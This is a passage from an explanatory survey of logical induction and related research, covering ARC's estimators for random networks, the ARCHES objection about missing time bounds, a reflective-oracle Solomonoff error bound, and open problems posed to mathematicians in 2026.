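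ARC reported in 2025 that it had matched sampling on several problems with random inputs, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for simple, wide neural networks with random weights. The method uses no samples and is more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that researchers have to find and explain. ARC's 2026 overview says that its researchers do not fully understand a single non-trivial case of this problem, and it calls continued failure "a huge red flag".

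The approach also lacks a definition of the kind of argument it permits. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a rule never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, but it has not made the rule precise. When ARC calls two facts "subjectively" uncorrelated, it appeals to the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. Logical induction was an attempt to define such a gambler, but only for the long run.

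### Guarantees without deadlines

That limitation is the most common complaint about logical induction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* objects both to the missing estimates of computing time and to the fact that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with given resources can achieve. A theory that filled these gaps could predict the results of some machine learning experiments, making them unnecessary.

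Oesterheld and colleagues reply that people should not expect a theory to determine how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture. Such a theory "cannot exist", they write, so one can only require a limited agent to learn over a long series of problems, not to bet evenly on the binary digits of π from the start. They compare this standard with the "bounded optimality" of the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, which is met by the best program that a particular machine can run. Bounded optimality applies within a fixed time, but that program is usually hard to find, while the auction gives a BRIA for any list of hypotheses.

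The reply is right about fully general guarantees, since no program can calculate how long a logical inductor needs for each theorem of PA. But this does not rule out useful narrower bounds. The matching sampling principle includes an explicit time limit and error, and ARC's results for random networks show that an estimator can sometimes do better than sampling.

An incomplete model predicts some things and leaves others open. For example, a model might say that every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, but predict nothing about the odd-numbered bits. Solomonoff's prior can fail to learn even this rule if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) constructs a forecaster whose predictions converge to every correct model in a given infinite list. A trader in a logical inductor resembles an incomplete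 model, since it bets on some sentences and ignores the rest.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, adds a bound on the total error. The predictor is a weighted mixture of programs that can ask a "reflective oracle" about the behaviour of other programs, including programs that use the same oracle. To avoid paradoxes, the oracle may answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. Suppose a computable model says that the probability of the next bit being 1 lies within a certain range, and let d_t be the distance of the tth forecast from that range. If the model is correct, then

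2 × (expected value of d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …) ≤ (K + C) × ln 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the model, and C is a constant that does not depend on the model.

The proof compares the predictor with a rival that makes the same forecasts, except that it moves any forecast outside the range to the nearest permitted value. The rival is one of the programs in the mixture, and its weight, which depends on the length of its description, limits how far its score can exceed the predictor's. Each correction raises the rival's expected score by at least 2d_t², so the expected total of 2d_t² cannot exceed that limit. If K + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, however long the sequence continues.

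The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen, and no program can compute the predictor, because it depends on the oracle. Kusum also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next prediction. Under this assumption, the predictor's average error converges to 0 on every sequence, which helps with calibration. For logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues prove in general only that the average error keeps returning close to 0, and they need an extra condition on how soon the answers arrive to prove that it converges. The answers to hard computations usually arrive long after the next prediction, so the bound does not resolve the objection in *ARCHES*. LIA's limit on each trader's winnings is a similar kind of bound, but far looser.

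### Problems for mathematicians in 2026

In September 2026, Levine's *Math for AI Safety* invited mathematicians to work on a list of open problems arranged by field. The section on logic describes logical induction as one way for a program to have graded confidence before it finds a proof, but the problem it poses is about the length of proofs, not logical induction. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. The problem is to determine how long the shortest proof of P can be when the first proof has k symbols. The answer matters for programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate, because a real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. While checking this problem, an AI model found a gap in Andrew Critch's published proof of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch corrected the theorem's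 hypothesis in July 2026.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants specialists to extend its estimators to the kinds of function they know best, including Turing machines and systems from condensed matter physics. It has also started a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks. In its research agenda *Probabilistic Methods*, the British government's AI Security Institute asks for better ways to estimate the probability of rare and dangerous behaviour, and for logical systems that combine formal verification with probabilistic reasoning so that people can check informal arguments more easily.
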